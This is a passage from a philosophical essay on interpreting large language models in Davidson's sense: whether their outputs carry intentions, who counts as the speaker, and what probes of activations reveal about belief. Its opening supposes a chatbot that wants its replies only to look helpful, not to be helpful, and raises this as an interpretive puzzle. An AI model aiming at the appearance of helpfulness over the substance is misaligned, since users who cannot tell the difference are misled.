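Lederman and Simon Goldstein have since applied interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants. The approach is attractive because, if we suppose that a chatbot wants to help its user, we can predict roughly what it will do with a broken program, a request for a recipe or a letter in Mandarin, without knowing anything about its weights. But a chatbot that wanted its replies to *look* helpful would behave the same way in most cases, so the evidence to decide between these two desires has to come from cases where users can't tell helpful replies from ones that only look helpful.

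The Robespierre example needs a further test. Someone who has Robespierre in mind can say where he practised law, and will still be talking about him ten minutes later. One could stop ChatGPT's text after the first clue, that Starlight was born in the 18th century, and generate the rest a hundred times. If every version described Robespierre, this would support the idea that ChatGPT had already chosen him. If some versions described Napoleon, "Starlight" didn't yet refer to anyone, and ChatGPT would have to form the intention to refer to someone later, if at all. A model that reasons before it replies could choose the person in its reasoning, and should then pass the test.

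### The case against communicative intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helps determine what she said, even though her listeners had every reason to interpret her differently. They extend the point to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have had some other meaning, and a speaker has to pick out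 one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

These intentions needn't be conscious. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Sita intends to talk about the animal because her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat". They give several reasons why a language model lacks even this:

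- Breaking text into tokens loses information about which units have a meaning.
- The letters of "bat" get the same numerical code whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.
- Training only rewards the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs the model has are about which tokens occur together.
- Because of the random choice of tokens, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of expressing one thought.

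The point about codes is true only of the model's input. As Millière and Buckner explain, each layer of the network updates a token's vector (its list of numbers) using other tokens. After a few layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have a very different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. A researcher could therefore test for an intention by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard. The researcher would find the internal difference between the two meanings, reverse it just after the model has written "A bat is stuck in the window", and see whether the story continues with wings or with a broken handle. If the reversal reliably changes which kind of bat the story is about, an internal state that distinguishes the two meanings explains what the model writes.

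The argument from training is also weak. Developers train a model to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that the model does nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the "redescription fallacy." Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people do other things too.

But Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument works well against sentences that are merely scored. They point out that it would be very strange for Sita to say "A bat is stuck in the window" if she didn't know which kind of bat it was. A researcher can compute the log-probability of that sentence even if the model hasn't produced it and no context favours either meaning. Nobody has said anything, so there is no intention to find. Nearly all the sentences in a ranking by log-probability are like this.

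Davidson agrees that a speaker must intend her words to be interpreted in a certain way. But he thinks Turing was right that the only test for thought and meaning is whether a human interpreter can find them, so he wouldn't decide whether a machine has such intentions by considering its design.

Some philosophers deny that meaning needs intentions. Millière and Buckner report Steffen Koch's view that a model's design takes the place of an intention because it ensures that the model uses names as people have used them before. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on a name's reference. If they are right, a model's sentences can be about Shakespeare. But Davidson's interpreter is also looking for a speaker who believes some of those sentences and wants others to be true.

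### Network, assistant, conversation or authors?

If sentences from a language model do express beliefs and desires, there are at least four candidates for whose they are.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network | It produces every reply, and the log-probabilities are its outputs | It continues texts by people with opposite beliefs equally well |
| The assistant character | Its answers are fairly stable across many prompts | Its preferences can change with the job that the prompt describes |
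| A single conversation | Answers within it fit together best | It is brief and has learned very little of its own |
| The authors of the training text | They have bodies, lives and a shared world | There are millions of them, and they disagree |

Goldstein and Levinstein think that questions about representation mainly concern the network, and that questions about dispositions to act mainly concern the chatbot built on it. This seems sensible, because the network will continue either an astronomer's lecture or a flat-earther's pamphlet. An interpreter who treated all these continuations as one speaker's sincere statements would find that the speaker held both a sentence and its negation true.

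An alternative view, that the network believes neither writer and only wants to predict text, explains its training better than its behaviour. A system with that desire would have a reason to write monotonous text, in which the next word is always easy to predict, but a well-trained base model produces text about as varied as people's writing. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a pure language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world.

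The assistant character is a better candidate for the speaker. GPT-4o's preferences stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues reworded their questions, as one would expect from a single speaker. But models' preferences among countries changed with the deployment context, and Goldstein also assumes separate contexts in the argument about cycles of choices.

Experiments on credence give some support to treating a single conversation as the speaker. The models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments were usually more consistent within one piece of reasoning, and GPT-OSS-120B became almost fully coherent when Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions in one query. Chalmers suggests that when a model's verdict depends on the prompt, the model may have something like a belief relative to a context rather than a stable belief.

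The difficulty is that a conversation has hardly any history. Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and to speak English, but Davidson denies that it has thoughts, because it has never learned anything. A new conversation also begins with a full set of dispositions that it did nothing to acquire. But those dispositions result from the network's training rather than from chance, so it seems reasonable to count that training as part of the conversation's past.

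The people who wrote the training text easily satisfy the demands of "Turing's Test", and a base model's log-probabilities are evidence about what they say. But Davidson's method requires one speaker at one time. A prompt can narrow the range of writers, for example by giving the first half of a diary. The log-probabilities are then estimates of how this diarist would continue. An interpreter who studied them would be learning about the diarist indirectly, through a skilled imitation.

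The right candidate for the speaker therefore depends on the data. A base model's log-probabilities are mainly evidence about authors, while a post-trained model's verdicts, choices and actions are better evidence about the assistant as it appears in one conversation. Of the candidates so far, only this assistant gives answers coherent enough for Davidson's interpreter to have much hope of interpreting them.

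### Opening the head

Davidson limited his interpreter's evidence to what an observer could plainly see without instruments. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, quotes a 1994 remark in which Davidson rules out discovering a speaker's thoughts by "opening up his brain".

Strictly speaking, log-probabilities already break this rule. A user sees only the model's text. She could estimate the probability of "My luggage is lost." (log-probability −8.52) by running the model many thousands of times, because the sentence would appear about twice in every 10,000 runs. But a tautology with a log-probability of −35 would appear about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs. If she reads that number directly, she has looked inside the model, and it is hard to see why she should look only at the final step of the calculation.

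Gross argues that evidence from instruments might settle questions about meaning that behaviour leaves open. When someone says "I need a drink" and points to a bar, "drink" may have a separate meaning that covers only alcohol, or it may have its general meaning while the situation supplies the rest. Brain recordings might show the extra effort people make when they have to work out more than the words mean. It would also be relevant if a person could lose one use of the word and keep the other. Researchers could test this in a language model by disabling one use and checking whether the other survives.

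Chalmers prefers Lewis's version of radical interpretation, in which the interpreter has all the physical facts about Karl, including those about his brain. He proposes a computational counterpart, in which the interpreter works out a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from its algorithm, its weights and activations, and the relevant facts about its environment. Ideally, she would produce what he calls a thought log. For a system that plays chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody has all the facts about Karl's brain, but it is possible to have nearly all the corresponding facts about an artificial network.

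They still have to be connected with contents such as "It is raining". Chalmers finds two main ideas in philosophical theories of representation. On one, a state represents whatever it carries information about. On the other, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) tested both using the board game Othello. They trained a model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, according to Goldstein and Levinstein. When the researchers altered the activations for a square, the model predicted moves that fit the altered board.

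This is close to what Davidson wanted, except that the interpreter can also look inside the model. An interpreter who could see the board wouldn't have to understand the notation for the moves first, just as she can see the rabbit before she understands "Gavagai". But Othello is an easy case, because the game's whole world is a board of 64 squares. Millière and Buckner report later research suggesting that even there the model relied on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method for tracking the board.

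For ordinary sentences, researchers have looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. They might find a direction for likelihood instead, since true statements are often likelier. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). As a control, they trained a probe on texts that didn't state facts and that ended with either the token a model ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. This probe learned to detect likelihood, but it was generally poor at separating true statements from false ones, especially in sets where the false statements tended to be likelier, such as negated statements about which country a city is in. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so the models' activations contained information about truth beyond how likely a text was.

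Whether such probes detect *belief* is much less certain. Millière and Buckner describe tests by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. A probe that had learned nothing useful would have scored about 50 per cent, so the lower scores suggest that the probes had learned something correlated with truth in simple positive sentences and with falsehood in their negations, such as a resemblance to sentences in Wikipedia.

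Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four conditions for counting an internal state as belief-like. It should track the truth and be consistent across related sentences, the same method should find it across different topics, and the model should use it to produce its replies. According to Millière and Buckner, current methods don't meet this standard. There has been some progress on parts of it. For example, Lepori and colleagues found a direction that separates possible events from impossible ones, and it also worked on new collections of sentences. But possibility is a much weaker property than truth, and the work doesn't show that a model would act on the difference.

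Davidson also had a general objection to reading thoughts from a machine's workings. He argued that a program describes only the forms of symbols and the steps that transform them. An element that represents a dog for the designer doesn't automatically represent a dog for the machine, so someone could understand the whole program without knowing what the machine thinks or whether it thinks. Chalmers's proposal meets part of this objection by including facts about the environment. The probes for truth meet it in a way Davidson's interpreter couldn't, because the researchers began with sentences they understood and had already sorted into true and false.

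Even a perfect probe for truth would show only which sentences a speaker holds true, not which she would rather have true. Chalmers notes that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals. Researchers can train a probe for belief on facts they know independently of the model, such as where a city is. To train a probe for desire the same way, they would first need to know what the model wants.
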